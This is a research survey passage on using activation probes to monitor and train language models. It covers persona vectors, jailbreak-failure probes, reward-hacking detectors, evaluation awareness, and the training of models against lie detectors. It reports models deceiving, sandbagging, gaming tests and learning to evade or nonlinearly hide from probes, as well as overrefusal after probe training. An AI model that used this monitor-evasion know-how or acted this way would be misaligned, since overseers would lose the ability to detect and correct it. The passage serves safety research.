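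A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as malice or sycophancy. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, find one by prompting a model to show the trait, prompting it to suppress the trait, and comparing the activations. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a paper on what counts as an individual in a language model, credits them with showing that these vectors predict and control the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning produces. The predictor is the model's movement along the vector,

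shift = v·(h̄_after − h̄_before),

where v is the persona vector scaled to length 1 and h̄ is the average activation before or after fine-tuning.

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, applied the method to Qwen2.5-14B and had another model rate how strongly its replies expressed a trait, from 0 to 100. Fine-tuning on malicious replies moved the model further along the "evil" vector than fine-tuning on incorrect advice, and made its replies more malicious. They then trained a version to behave maliciously only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. Its projection onto the vector and its malice rating both rose sharply when the trigger was present and otherwise stayed near their starting level.

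Su and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational. The training data, or the trigger, could change both the projection and the behaviour without one causing the other. They also measure the projection from activations over the reply, so the wording of a malicious reply may itself raise the projection.

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, avoided the second problem by reading activations at the last token before the reply to each of 115 neutral prompts. They fine-tuned four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them, and took a reading every ten steps. To measure behaviour, they had GPT-4o rate each checkpoint's answers to a standard set of questions. They called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of the rated answers were misaligned.

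For each model, Nghiem and colleagues fitted a regression on four fine-tuning datasets to predict the misalignment rate from the shift in activations. They tested it on three other datasets, which gave 468 checkpoints, 217 of them dangerous. They tried an "evil" persona vector, a set of seven trait directions (including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking) and several simpler measures.

| What the monitor used | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | AUROC |
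|---|---|---|---|
| Shift along the "evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Shifts along seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Size of the shift in any direction | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

The persona vector missed only 8 dangerous checkpoints but flagged 64 of the 251 safe ones. The seven directions did much better, but only when the regression could capture nonlinear patterns. With a linear regression, they missed 16.6% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 21.1% of the safe ones.

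In the third row, the size of the shift, whatever its direction, ranked the checkpoints slightly better than the persona vector did. This suggests a third factor, the amount of training on harmful data. More of this training both moves the activations further and makes the model more misaligned, so almost any measure of movement will correlate with misalignment.

Two other studies found that much of this movement is common to different kinds of fine-tuning. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) compared 24 versions of Qwen3-8B-Base, each fine-tuned for a different trait. A shared direction made up about half the length of each version's shift in activations, and traits with opposite behaviours did not produce shifts in opposite directions. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a reading taken before fine-tuning predicted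 how far training would move the study's measure on each prompt. But the reading for one task predicted movement under another task nearly as well as it predicted movement under its own, and an educational control also raised the measure on average.

To check whether the seven directions reflect only the amount of training, Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the same questions about extreme sports, once with dangerous answers and, as a control, once with harmless ones. The dangerous answers produced misalignment rates of 7.4% to 26.4%, and the harmless ones at most 0.46%. In the Llama model, training on harmless answers moved the activations 72% as far as training on dangerous ones, but the predicted misalignment was only 21% as high. The existing monitors missed 6.2% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 0.9% of the safe ones. The seven directions therefore reflect something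 about what the model learned, not only how much it was trained.

Even so, the monitor mostly detected misalignment as it appeared. Of 24 runs that became dangerous, it flagged four before the behaviour crossed the 6% threshold, 16 at the same checkpoint, and four later.

### Safeguard failures in different contexts

A model's safeguards can hold under one system prompt and fail under another. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, measured this in seven models and examined the activations of one, Llama-2-13B-chat. They gave it 50 harmful requests, in a fixed form designed to get past its safeguards, under the default setting and under five system prompts that each described a personality trait, such as openness or agreeableness. None of the system prompts concerned safety, but the failure rate ranged from 6% to 38%.

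Park and colleagues trained a logistic-regression probe on the last token before the reply, using GPT-4's judgements of the 300 outcomes as labels. The probe separated failures from successes with an AUROC of up to 0.976. They then averaged the projections over the 50 requests in each of the six conditions. These averages correlated with the conditions' failure rates at r = 0.94.

This figure adds less to the AUROC than it seems to. If the average projection is m_F for failures and m_S for successes, a condition with failure rate f has an average projection of

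m̄ = f·m_F + (1 − f)·m_S = m_S + f·(m_F − m_S).

If m_F and m_S are about the same in every condition, the average rises linearly with the failure rate. Any probe that separates failures from successes well will therefore tend to produce a high correlation across conditions. The correlation is also very uncertain because it is based on only six points. If the conditions were a random sample of many possible conditions, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.54 to 0.99.

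A better test is whether the same direction works on system prompts that were not used to fit it. Park and colleagues tried it on 15 role prompts that users had shared online, such as "Math Teacher". The AUROC fell to 0.890 and the correlation to 0.61, so the projection accounted for about 37% of the variation in failure rates, down from 88%. A probe fitted to the new prompts reached a correlation of 0.85. Park and colleagues suggest that the probe may partly rely on features of the prompt family, and they say their results do not establish a causal role for the direction.

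*The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports a weaker correlation from a larger experiment. Its direction distinguishes a model's default assistant character from other roles, and its labels do not record whether a reply was harmful. In each conversation, the first turn asked the model to play one of 275 roles and answer an innocent question, and the second made a harmful request. The experiment paired each of 2,750 opening turns with 440 different harmful requests. The projection onto this direction in the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful replies in the second at 0.39 to 0.52.

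Activations near the assistant end of the scale very rarely led to harmful replies, but activations far from it were less informative. "Angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant character, yet the demon gave more harmful replies. The study also tested an intervention that kept the projection from falling below its typical value for the assistant. This reduced harmful replies to prompts that assigned harmful roles by nearly 60% and did not lower performance on four capability tests, so the correlation is probably at least partly causal.

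### Reward hacking in code

Reward hacking means earning a reward through a shortcut instead of doing the intended task, for example by deleting a test that a program fails. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes probes for it. Goodfire found a direction by taking the difference of means on simple synthetic code examples, then looked for internet texts that activated it strongly. It found passages about computers built to do well on speed tests and about a learning system that cheated by hiding information.

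Goodfire counted reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs across three large open models and three agent benchmarks. It reports that the probes catch cases missed by language models monitoring the written reasoning, and that they generalise well beyond their training data. Because hacking was so common, a monitor that flagged every run would be right up to 96% of the time, so a monitor's value depends on how rarely it flags honest runs. The texts that activate the probe direction suggest that it represents the idea of cheating, which a model might consider without cheating.

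In *HackTrace*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested such probes on labelled runs in which Qwen3-8B had up to three turns to solve a programming problem. In one setting it could edit the tests, and in the other it could change only its solution. GPT-5.4 judged whether the final files contained a shortcut, such as altered tests or hard-coded outputs. A human auditor, assisted by a language model, agreed with 97.0% of the labels in a sample of 305. The test set had 40,552 runs on 315 new problems, and 7,944 of those runs contained shortcuts.

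Models take shortcuts more often on some problems than on others, so a probe could score well just by recognising the problem. Jiang and colleagues controlled for this by comparing shortcuts only with honest attempts at the same problem, then averaging the AUROCs over problems.

| What the monitor used | Editable tests | Read-only tests | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple features of the final files | 0.991 | 0.973 | 0.985 |
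| Activations | 0.981 | 0.997 | 0.987 |
| Both | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.997 |

The combined monitor caught 99% of the shortcuts at a 1% false positive rate. The activations clearly contain relevant information, but the files contain most of it too, which is unsurprising because the labels describe the files. When the model could not edit the tests, the activations did better than the file features.

A probe can also give a reading before the model finishes its last turn. Three quarters of the way through, the activation probe had an AUROC of 0.949. The model may already have written the shortcut by then, and Jiang and colleagues do not claim to detect it in advance.

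These results are limited evidence about dishonesty because the instructions told the model to make the tests pass "by any means necessary" and, in the read-only setting, stated that printing the expected outputs would count as success. The probe therefore detects a way of writing code, which the model may or may not represent as cheating.

Jiang and colleagues also showed that a probe's performance depends heavily on which behaviour its training labels record. They trained the same probes to recognise only shortcuts that worked, meaning that the program passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. Among the training runs with editable tests, only 294 of 11,003 shortcuts met this condition, so about 97% of the shortcuts counted as negative examples. Two designs of the new probes still detected successful shortcuts, with AUROCs of 0.968 and 0.987, but their AUROCs for shortcuts in general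 were only 0.650 and 0.303. The second probe usually scored honest attempts as more suspicious than shortcuts.

### Answers that a model refuses to give

Some probes predict what a model would say if it did not refuse. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, asked three small models for figures that they normally decline to give, such as the average IQ of people in an occupation. The researchers used prompts that overcome the refusal to get a number for each occupation, country or politician, and used these numbers as labels for the probes. Many of the questions have no reliable answer, and the probes were meant only to predict what the models would say.

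The probe used the activation at the last token of a different, harmless prompt, such as "This document describes" followed by the name of the occupation. For Gemma 2 9B, the largest of the three models, the predictions on held-out examples typically correlated with the model's answers at around 0.7, and for some attributes above 0.9. Results for the two smaller models were much weaker.

Shrivastava and Holtzman then checked the probes against a different behaviour. They had the models compare up to 15,000 random pairs, for example by asking which of two occupations had the higher value, and used the Bradley–Terry model to turn the choices into a single ranking. This model gives each item i a strength βᵢ such that

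P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + e^(−(βᵢ − βⱼ))).

The estimated strengths are those that best fit the observed choices. In Gemma 2 9B, their rank correlation with the probe's predictions was above 0.7 for two attributes of occupations, average IQ and the percentage of women.

The labels and the test came from the same model but used different questions, so the test does more than repeat the fitting task. The correlation is somewhat inflated because Shrivastava and Holtzman report the best layer for each attribute. They also suggest that the models use the information, which a correlation can't establish. For instance, a probe for IQ might detect an occupation's prestige, while the model compares occupations using something else related to prestige.

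*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) includes controls for both problems. Its probes predict how much Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B prefer a task, using labels derived from each model's own choices between pairs of tasks. The study tests the probes on 1,000 separate tasks, compares them with a baseline that uses only the text, and steers the models along the probe direction to see whether their choices change. It concludes that the direction represents the model's evaluation of a task.

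### Evaluation awareness and deception

Models may behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) used a probe to score how much a prompt looks like ordinary use rather than a test, and examined whether changing that score would also change how often models deceive. The probe reads activations from Llama 3.3 70B and was trained on contrasting examples of test prompts and ordinary use.

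The researchers began with 371 role-play scenarios that give the model a reason to lie. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote each scenario seven times in a more natural style, and the researchers selected the version with the highest probe score. The average score rose from 0.056 to 0.073, and the share of prompts above the cutoff rose from 14.8% to 26.4%. Six models then answered the original and the selected version of each scenario, and a panel of three language models classified the answers as honest, deceptive or refusals.

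With the rewritten prompts, deceptive answers fell by 39.1 percentage points in Llama 3.3 70B, 35.6 in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 29.1 in Claude Opus 4.1, and about 23 in both GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B. Larger increases in the score were also associated with more switches away from deception, particularly in Llama, Gemini and Claude. The exception was GPT-OSS-20B, which gave 291 deceptive answers to the original prompts and 281 to the rewritten ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. In that model, larger increases in the score were not associated with more switches.

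Every model received the same prompts, with the same scores, so the exception shows that an increase in the score was not enough to reduce deception. Xiong and colleagues interpret the flat result as a sign that the smaller model lacks evaluation awareness. The probe can't confirm this because it never reads that model's activations. For five of the six models, including this one, the score describes how another model processes the prompt.

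The rewriting also changed the task. In one original scenario, the model plays an employee who missed a deadline and may want to shift the blame, and the manager asks what happened. In the rewritten version, a user who missed a deadline asks what to tell the manager. Claude made an excuse in the first case and advised honesty in the second. Playing a character gives a model a reason to lie that giving advice does not, whether or not either prompt looks like a test.

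Rewriting could thus raise the score and reduce deception through separate mechanisms. Xiong and colleagues used random rewrites as a control, and these barely changed the scores, but that doesn't show what would happen to deception if the score rose while the model stayed in character. The rewrites they discarded could help separate the two effects, since many presumably made the same switch to asking for advice but scored lower. If those rewrites reduced deception just as much, the higher score would explain little of the reduction.

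### What the successful predictions have in common

Most of the successful probes were trained on labels of the model's own behaviour. These labels came from judgements of its code or replies, or from its own answers and choices. The detector that Li and colleagues used on deceptive agents was likewise trained on the outcomes of the agents' runs. Such labels are not necessary, however, because persona vectors are derived from prompts that ask for a trait, and the Assistant Axis is derived from roles.

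In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Its score at the last token was higher in agents that refused harmful tasks than in agents that carried them out. The refusing agents' replies began with an extra phrase, which could have affected both the score and the refusal. But steering along the probe's direction also made an agent refuse, so the probe measures something the model uses.

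It is also unclear whether labels taken from behaviour produce better directions. Nghiem and colleagues tried seven directions fitted to the observed misalignment rates. The best monitor built on these directions missed 19.8% of the dangerous checkpoints, while the best one built on trait directions from prompts missed 1.8%. But when both used linear regression, the fitted directions had the higher AUROC (0.960 against 0.936). Both kinds of monitor used observed behaviour to convert the readings into a predicted rate.

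Most of the headline results are correlations or AUROCs, so few of these successes depend on the scores' absolute values. They also differ from the Datalog results in what they compare. Jiang and colleagues' AUROC compares shortcuts with honest attempts at the same problem, so it directly measures how well the score tracks behaviour, whereas the Datalog probe's AUROC compared two kinds of puzzle.

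Nghiem and colleagues applied their LoRA monitors, with the same cutoff, to runs that updated all the weights. The monitors still ranked checkpoints well, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.93, but they missed about 22% of the dangerous ones. In these runs, the activations made nearly all of their movement within 10 steps, compared with about 60 under LoRA, so the relation between distance and misalignment seen under LoRA no longer held.

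Internal scores mostly predict behaviour under conditions close to those they were fitted on, and their accuracy usually drops elsewhere. Park and colleagues' correlation fell from 0.94 to 0.61 on a new family of prompts. Nghiem and colleagues' monitor transferred well to new datasets and to the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. On Qwen 2.5 14B, the same type of monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint until they refitted it on that model's own runs, after which it missed 16.4%. The monitors also needed suitable examples of misalignment. Without the datasets of harmful advice and dangerous sports tips, they missed 68% of dangerous checkpoints. They also failed on models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began, and recalibration did not make them reliable on those models.

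## What happens when the score becomes the training target

Developers can train a model to lower a probe's score, partly to save money. *Features as Rewards* (2026), a Goodfire paper about reducing false claims, uses small probes and estimates that grading the first 300 training steps with Gemini 2.5 Pro and web search instead would have cost about $344,064. A probe might also reward the way a model arrives at an answer. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, give this as a reason to train against probes, but warn that a monitor may stop being reliable once it becomes a target.

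*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) quotes Goodhart's law as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The law can apply to probe scores. A harmfulness score is informative because harmful replies scored higher than harmless ones in the data that researchers used to fit and test the probe. Training the model to lower this score favours any change that does so, including changes that never occurred in those data, and some of them may leave the replies as harmful as before.

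### Two ways to lower a score

Suppose a model writes reply y to prompt x with probability π(y|x), and a probe gives that reply the score s(h), where h is the activation that the model computes for it. The average score is

S = Σ_y π(y|x)·s(h(x,y)).

Both factors depend on the model's weights, so the gradient that training follows has two parts:

∇S = Σ_y s(h(x,y))·∇π(y|x) + Σ_y π(y|x)·∇s(h(x,y)).

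When a model is trained to lower its expected probe score, the gradient has two terms. The term with ∇π, the gradient of the reply probabilities, changes behaviour by making high-scoring replies less likely. The term with ∇s, the gradient of the score, changes the activations the model computes for the replies but not the replies themselves.

Suppose harmful replies score 2 and harmless ones −2. If training shifts the activations so that every score drops by 3, the scores become −1 and −5. The probe now classifies everything as harmless, although the model still writes the same replies with the same probabilities.

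Changing the text a model writes does not always remove the unwanted behaviour. A model can lower its average score by learning to word its lies so that the probe misses them.

### Frozen and updated probes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* describes experiments in which probes were the only safety signal. The harmfulness experiments used two models that comply with most harmful requests. One was Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which never learned to refuse them, and the other was a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct whose refusals the researchers had removed. They fitted a linear probe at layer 19 on 750 harmful and 750 harmless replies from a public dataset. At each of 50 training steps, the model then answered eight harmful and eight harmless prompts from other datasets, and the probe scored every token of its replies. The training adjusted a LoRA adapter to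 reduce

L = mean over tokens of max(0, 1 + s(h)) + β·KL(p_base ‖ p_θ).

The first term includes a margin. A token with a score of 0.5 adds 1.5 to the loss, a token with a score of −0.4 still adds 0.6, and a token at −1 or below adds nothing. Tokens must therefore score clearly on the harmless side to avoid a penalty, but lowering their scores past −1 doesn't reduce this term further.

The second term penalises drift from the original model. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models give every next token the same probability, and grows when the trained model gives low probability to tokens that were likely under the original. The researchers computed it only on ordinary instructions, so it did not directly penalise changes in the model's answers to harmful requests. The weight β was 16 for Mistral and 4 for Llama.

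The researchers compared three ways of handling the probe. They left the frozen probe unchanged. They trained the continuously updated probe further after every step, starting from its current weights and using the same 1,500 labelled replies, run through the changed model. They trained the retrained probe from scratch each time. They also tried a "polytope" of 16 nonlinear probes, which counts a token as harmful if any of the 16 scores is above 0.

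The researchers selected the checkpoint from each run with the lowest StrongREJECT score on 100 harmful prompts, among those that kept at least 95% of the original model's average performance on tests of knowledge, maths and instruction following. The table shows scores on 40 other harmful requests. In the "prefilled" columns, the tester wrote the opening words of a compliant reply and the model continued it. The last two rows are for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of replies and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one.

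| Training | Mistral | Mistral, prefilled | Llama | Llama, prefilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Frozen linear probe | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Updated linear probe | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Retrained linear probe | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Updated polytope | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| DPO, 750 pairs | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| DPO, 5,000 pairs | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.76 |

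With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero while the models continued to give harmful answers. This happened because, as in the example above, the activations of harmful and harmless replies shifted together against the probe's direction until the harmful ones crossed the cutoff. The two groups remained separable.

Updating the probe removes most of the benefit of such a shift. In the example, refitting would move the probe's zero point to near −3 on the old scale, and the harmful replies would score about 2 again. But replies that resemble the harmless examples should still score low after refitting. The updated probes rotated by up to about 90 degrees during training.

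DPO reduced harmfulness on Mistral too, but its effect was much weaker when the tester had written the start of the model's reply. In a separate comparison on Mistral, where every method used the same paired data, probe training balanced safety and utility better with up to 1,000 pairs, and DPO caught up at 5,000. On Llama, DPO did best against attacks that append an automatically optimised string to the request.

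Average utility fell by at most 5%, but only because the selection rule excluded checkpoints that lost more. Instruction following declined most. On Llama, its score fell from 0.58 to 0.51 with either updated detector, while knowledge and maths scores held steady or rose. The instruction-following test had 100 questions, so a difference of this size could be chance.

### Harmless answers that still score high

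For the models trained against updated probes, explicit refusals made up at most 1% of the selected checkpoints' replies to harmful requests. Some replies redirected the request to something harmless, and others looked like compliance but contained nothing usable. A large share, especially on Mistral, was broken text such as endless repetition. The probe loss penalises activations that look harmful but doesn't specify what a good reply would be, so all of these outcomes satisfy it.

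In one case, the trained Llama model answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe, explaining that a "bomb" in cooking is an especially delicious dish. The researchers then fitted a new linear probe to the trained model and scored a similar reply token by token. The probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb", even though the reply was harmless.

The researchers describe that reply as benign on average, with a mean reading of 0.37. If this is the raw score, for which anything above 0 counts as harmful, the recipe as a whole would count as harmful. The probe may have reacted to the topic, or to how the model represented the user's request. In either case, anyone using the score to judge the output would have raised a false alarm.

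### Honesty under pressure

To improve honesty, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* trained Qwen3-14B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. The probes were built from examples in which a prompt told a model to deceive, and the loss covered layers 20 to 35. On 100 MASK examples, training against continuously updated probes raised the honesty score from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe, 0.70 with the nonlinear polytope and 0.75 with a linear polytope. Average performance on the utility tests stayed close to the original model's.

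Unlike the replies to harmful requests, these replies did not break down. When prompted for an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original model produced one with invented whistleblowers and an invented declassified memo. After training with the polytope, its reply was that the dinosaur was real and that no credible evidence suggested otherwise.

The size of the improvement is less certain. The researchers chose the most honest of up to 30 checkpoints using the same 100 examples on which they report the result, so some of the gain is probably luck. A score based on 100 examples also has a standard error of about 5 points. The gains varied by type of question. On questions about statistics, the linear probe left honesty at 0.60, while the nonlinear polytope raised it to 0.90.

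### When a lie detector helps to label the training data

Cundy and Gleave studied a less direct use of probes, in which the probe only helped to decide which replies the training data would mark as preferred. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with background information, a truthful answer and an answer that contradicts the background. Their lie detector was a logistic probe on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fitted on 5% of the examples.

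The experiment assumes that ordinary labellers prefer a deceptive answer to a truthful one unless the detector warns them. The truthful answer is worth 1, a lie the detector misses is worth 2, and a lie it catches is worth −1. Cundy and Gleave used the Bradley–Terry model to turn these values into random choices, so an undetected lie beats the truth about 73% of the time. They then trained models on the choices with either DPO or GRPO.

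If the detector catches a share t of all lies, a model that lies without regard to the detector earns on average

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t.

Indiscriminate lying earns less than the 1 that honesty earns whenever t, the share of lies the detector catches, is above one third. Yet GRPO training with detectors that caught up to about 70% of lies produced models that lied in more than 85% of their answers. These models must therefore have learned to produce the lies that the detector misses. Cundy and Gleave confirm that the models' answers almost always escaped the detector that had helped to label their data.

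Three factors determined whether training produced honesty or evasion:

- **Detector sensitivity.** A GRPO model trained with a detector that caught 95% of lies lied in 8% of its answers. With one that caught 57%, the figure was 93%.
- **Exploration.** GRPO tries out several of the model's own answers to each question, so it can discover lies that go undetected. DPO learns from one fixed pair per question. DPO models lied in fewer than 25% of their answers at realistic detector sensitivities.
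- **The penalty for drift.** Both methods penalised departures from a reference model. With GRPO and a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought the lying rate close to zero. With a weak one, about 90% of the answers were undetected lies. At the weakest setting they all followed one stilted template, which began by announcing a cautious response.

The detector remained somewhat useful. Nearly all answers from the model that lied 93% of the time scored below the detector's cutoff, but many still scored far above truthful answers. A lower cutoff would have caught many of these lies, though with more false alarms. An auditor would know to lower the cutoff only after finding lies some other way, such as by comparing the answers with the background information.

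The setting is somewhat artificial, since all the results come from one dataset, a simple rule stood in for human labellers, and the starting model already had honesty training. Cundy and Gleave expect more capable models to need fewer examples to learn which lies go undetected, so a detector sensitive enough for an 8-billion-parameter model may not be for a larger one.

### Using scores without passing gradients through the probe

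Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, compared the two parts of the gradient directly by rerunning the harmfulness experiments on the same two base models. In one version, training followed the gradient through the probe into the activations. In the other, the score was a reinforcement learning reward, a plain number attached to each piece of text, so the term with ∇s dropped out.

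On 1,000 held-out replies, the AUROC of the original, unchanged probe fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates when training passed gradients through the probe. This happened whether the probe used in training was frozen or updated. A newly trained linear probe still reached 0.84 to 0.86. When the same probe served only as a reward, the original probe kept an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86.

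After 400 updates on Mistral, the original probe's AUROC had dropped to 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful replies below harmless ones. A uniform shift would have left the AUROC unchanged, so gradients through the probe must also have altered how the activations of harmful and harmless replies differ.

Fel and colleagues' best-performing method applied a difference-of-means probe to a frozen copy of the original model. They ran the trained model's replies through this copy, so changes in the trained model's own activations could not affect the reward. The "safe prompts" in the table are harmless questions that sound dangerous.

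| Model and training | StrongREJECT score | Safe prompts answered | Original probe, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, none | 0.70 | 98% | 0.87 |
| Mistral, gradient through the probe | 0.16 | 98% | 0.64 |
| Mistral, reward from a frozen copy | 0.01 | 80% | 0.84 |
| Llama, none | 0.71 | 98% | 0.87 |
| Llama, gradient through the probe | 0.19 | 90% | 0.52 |
| Llama, reward from a frozen copy | 0.01 | 86% | 0.85 |

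The reward made the models less harmful and kept the original probe usable, but also made them refuse harmless questions more often. There was only one run per setting, and the AUROC does not measure whether the old cutoff would still work.

In a second experiment, Fel and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on number puzzles where it could read the target from a file it had been told not to open. Ordinary GRPO raised the share of attempts that opened the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. Subtracting an internal score from the reward nearly eliminated this, and by the end the model solved 96% to 98% of the puzzles honestly. The original probe's balanced accuracy, which does depend on a cutoff, fell from 0.98 to 0.57 when gradients passed through the score and to between 0.87 and 0.90 when they did not. A newly trained probe recovered a balanced accuracy of 0.97 to 0.98.

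Keeping gradients out of the probe does more to keep the probe accurate than to keep the model well behaved. Cundy and Gleave's detector also had no gradients passing through it, and many of their models still learned to deceive. In Fel and colleagues' longer runs, training on the frozen copy's reward led to a milder version of this problem. After 400 updates on Mistral and 1,000 on Llama, the original probe still had an AUROC of about 0.85 and harmfulness was still 0.01. But the models now answered harmful requests with long moralising monologues or chains of refusal phrases, and they answered only 40% and 58% of safe prompts.

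How easily a model can evade a probe also depends on the probe's design. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that probes averaging over tokens, or reading only the last one, became easy to evade as replies grew longer during training. The paper's final probe learned which tokens to weight, which made its score less sensitive to reply length.

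Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* used probe scores as rewards for correcting or retracting false claims, and found that the probe still worked as a monitor afterwards. According to *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a forum post reviewing this research, the resulting model was 58% less likely to make false claims. That figure is for the model with probes flagging its claims for correction, so it doesn't show how much the model improved by itself.

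### The dispute over training on internals

Critics call training on interpretability signals "the most forbidden technique", a phrase from the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. They argue mainly that internal readings are useful as a test because the model was not trained on them. When developers train only on outputs, an auditor can look inside the model for signs that its good behaviour is superficial. Training on those signs as well may remove them without fixing the problem, and the auditor could then no longer use them to detect it.

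Defenders reply that all alignment training optimises some imperfect measure, and that internal measures should not be ruled out in advance. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* argues that developers may train on a measure as long as they keep other measures, uncorrelated with it, for checking. It argues that probes suit this rule because researchers can hold back some fitted on different data or at different layers. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, a forum post from February 2026, claims only that a brain-like version of such training is a "not-obviously-doomed" research direction, and allows that it may not be viable at all. Its author later added a scenario in which a system already has two deceptive plans, only one of which would set off the probe. A reward based on the probe would then favour the other plan, much as GRPO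 favoured undetected lies.

The evidence so far is mixed on whether held-back probes are independent enough of the probe used in training. Fel and colleagues applied gradients through a probe at layer 19, but the original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 upwards. A probe held back at a neighbouring layer would have failed along with the one used in training.

Regularly refitting the probe makes training more effective, but it also pushes the model to stop encoding the property in any form that a linear probe can read. For example, suppose x is the unwanted property and c is an unrelated feature, both +1 or −1 at random. If the activation contains c and the product xc, neither correlates with x, so a linear probe does no better than chance. A later layer can still recover x by multiplying the two, because c·xc = x.

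Fel and colleagues produced a code of roughly this kind in a small network by repeatedly removing the direction that encoded an unwanted feature. When they did this at least every ten steps, a linear probe explained at most 1.4% of the feature's variation, while a nonlinear probe explained 99%. The network's accuracy stayed at 0.80, above the 0.65 possible without the feature, so the network was still using the feature.

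Results from language models weaken the claim that training on internals always destroys monitoring. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* refitted its probes after every step, and fresh linear probes still reached an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty. In Fel and colleagues' long runs, a nonlinear probe improved on a fresh linear one by only 0.02 to 0.04, about as much as in models without harmfulness training. These results come from models of at most 14 billion parameters and mostly from short runs, and Fel and colleagues say it is unknown whether they hold for frontier models. Fel and colleagues work at Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in the answer because it offers a platform for training models this way.

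None of these experiments directly rewarded a model for evading its probe. Other research has found that models explicitly trained to evade probes can learn to evade some of them.

### Evidence that remains after training

Once a probe has served as a training target, its own score is weak evidence that the training worked, because the training would have lowered the score whether or not it worked. A fresh probe, fitted to the trained model, can show whether the property is still decodable, but its AUROC is almost no evidence of how the model behaves. On Mistral, fresh linear probes reached an AUROC of 0.88 after training against a frozen probe and 0.87 after training against an updated one, while the StrongREJECT scores were 0.61 and 0.06. The fresh probes were tested on stored replies with known labels, so the test measured whether the model's activations distinguish harmful text from harmless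 text, which they can do whether or not the model writes harmful text itself.

Evidence about behaviour has to come from tests that were not used for training or for choosing the checkpoint. Fel and colleagues ran one such test for reward hacking. They gave the models trained on number puzzles a set of chess puzzles, with the solution in a forbidden file. The original model opened the file in 30% of attempts, and the model trained with ordinary GRPO opened it in 99%. The models trained with an internal penalty opened it in at most 0.4%, although their training had included no chess.

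To test whether the reduction in harmfulness would last, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* fine-tuned its safer Llama models on 400 ordinary, harmless conversations. The StrongREJECT score of the model trained against an updated polytope rose from 0.09 to 0.83, higher than before its safety training. The standard Llama 3 8B Instruct, which still had its conventional refusal training, went from 0.11 to 0.12 after the same fine-tuning. One possible explanation, which the researchers did not test, is that the probe training made a small adjustment to a model without refusals, and further training easily overrode it.

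## Whether a probe recognises lies unlike those it was trained on

An auditor who suspects a new model of lying has no labelled examples of its lies. Any probe the auditor uses has to be trained on other lies, usually ones that researchers asked a model to tell. The probe helps only if it also detects lies with a different motive or form.

### The strategic-deception probe and its corrected result

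The best-known test is *Detecting strategic deception using linear probes* (2025), by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research. They fitted a logistic regression to the activations of Llama-3.3-70B on simple statements, each preceded by an instruction to be honest or deceptive. They tested the probe on longer scenarios in which the same model concealed insider trading, lied while playing a role, or did badly on purpose in a safety evaluation. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. When the cutoff was set so that the probe flagged 1% of ordinary chat replies, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

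Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still judged the probe insufficient as a robust defence. They suspected that it partly detects text related to deception, because it responded far less to ordinary chat. If so, a false positive rate of 1% on ordinary chat is a poor guide to the rate in honest conversations about fraud or secrets.

The released code had set the cutoff from single tokens instead of averages over replies. Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute corrected this error in June 2026, and the share of lies caught on the role-play test set fell from 96% to 73.2%.

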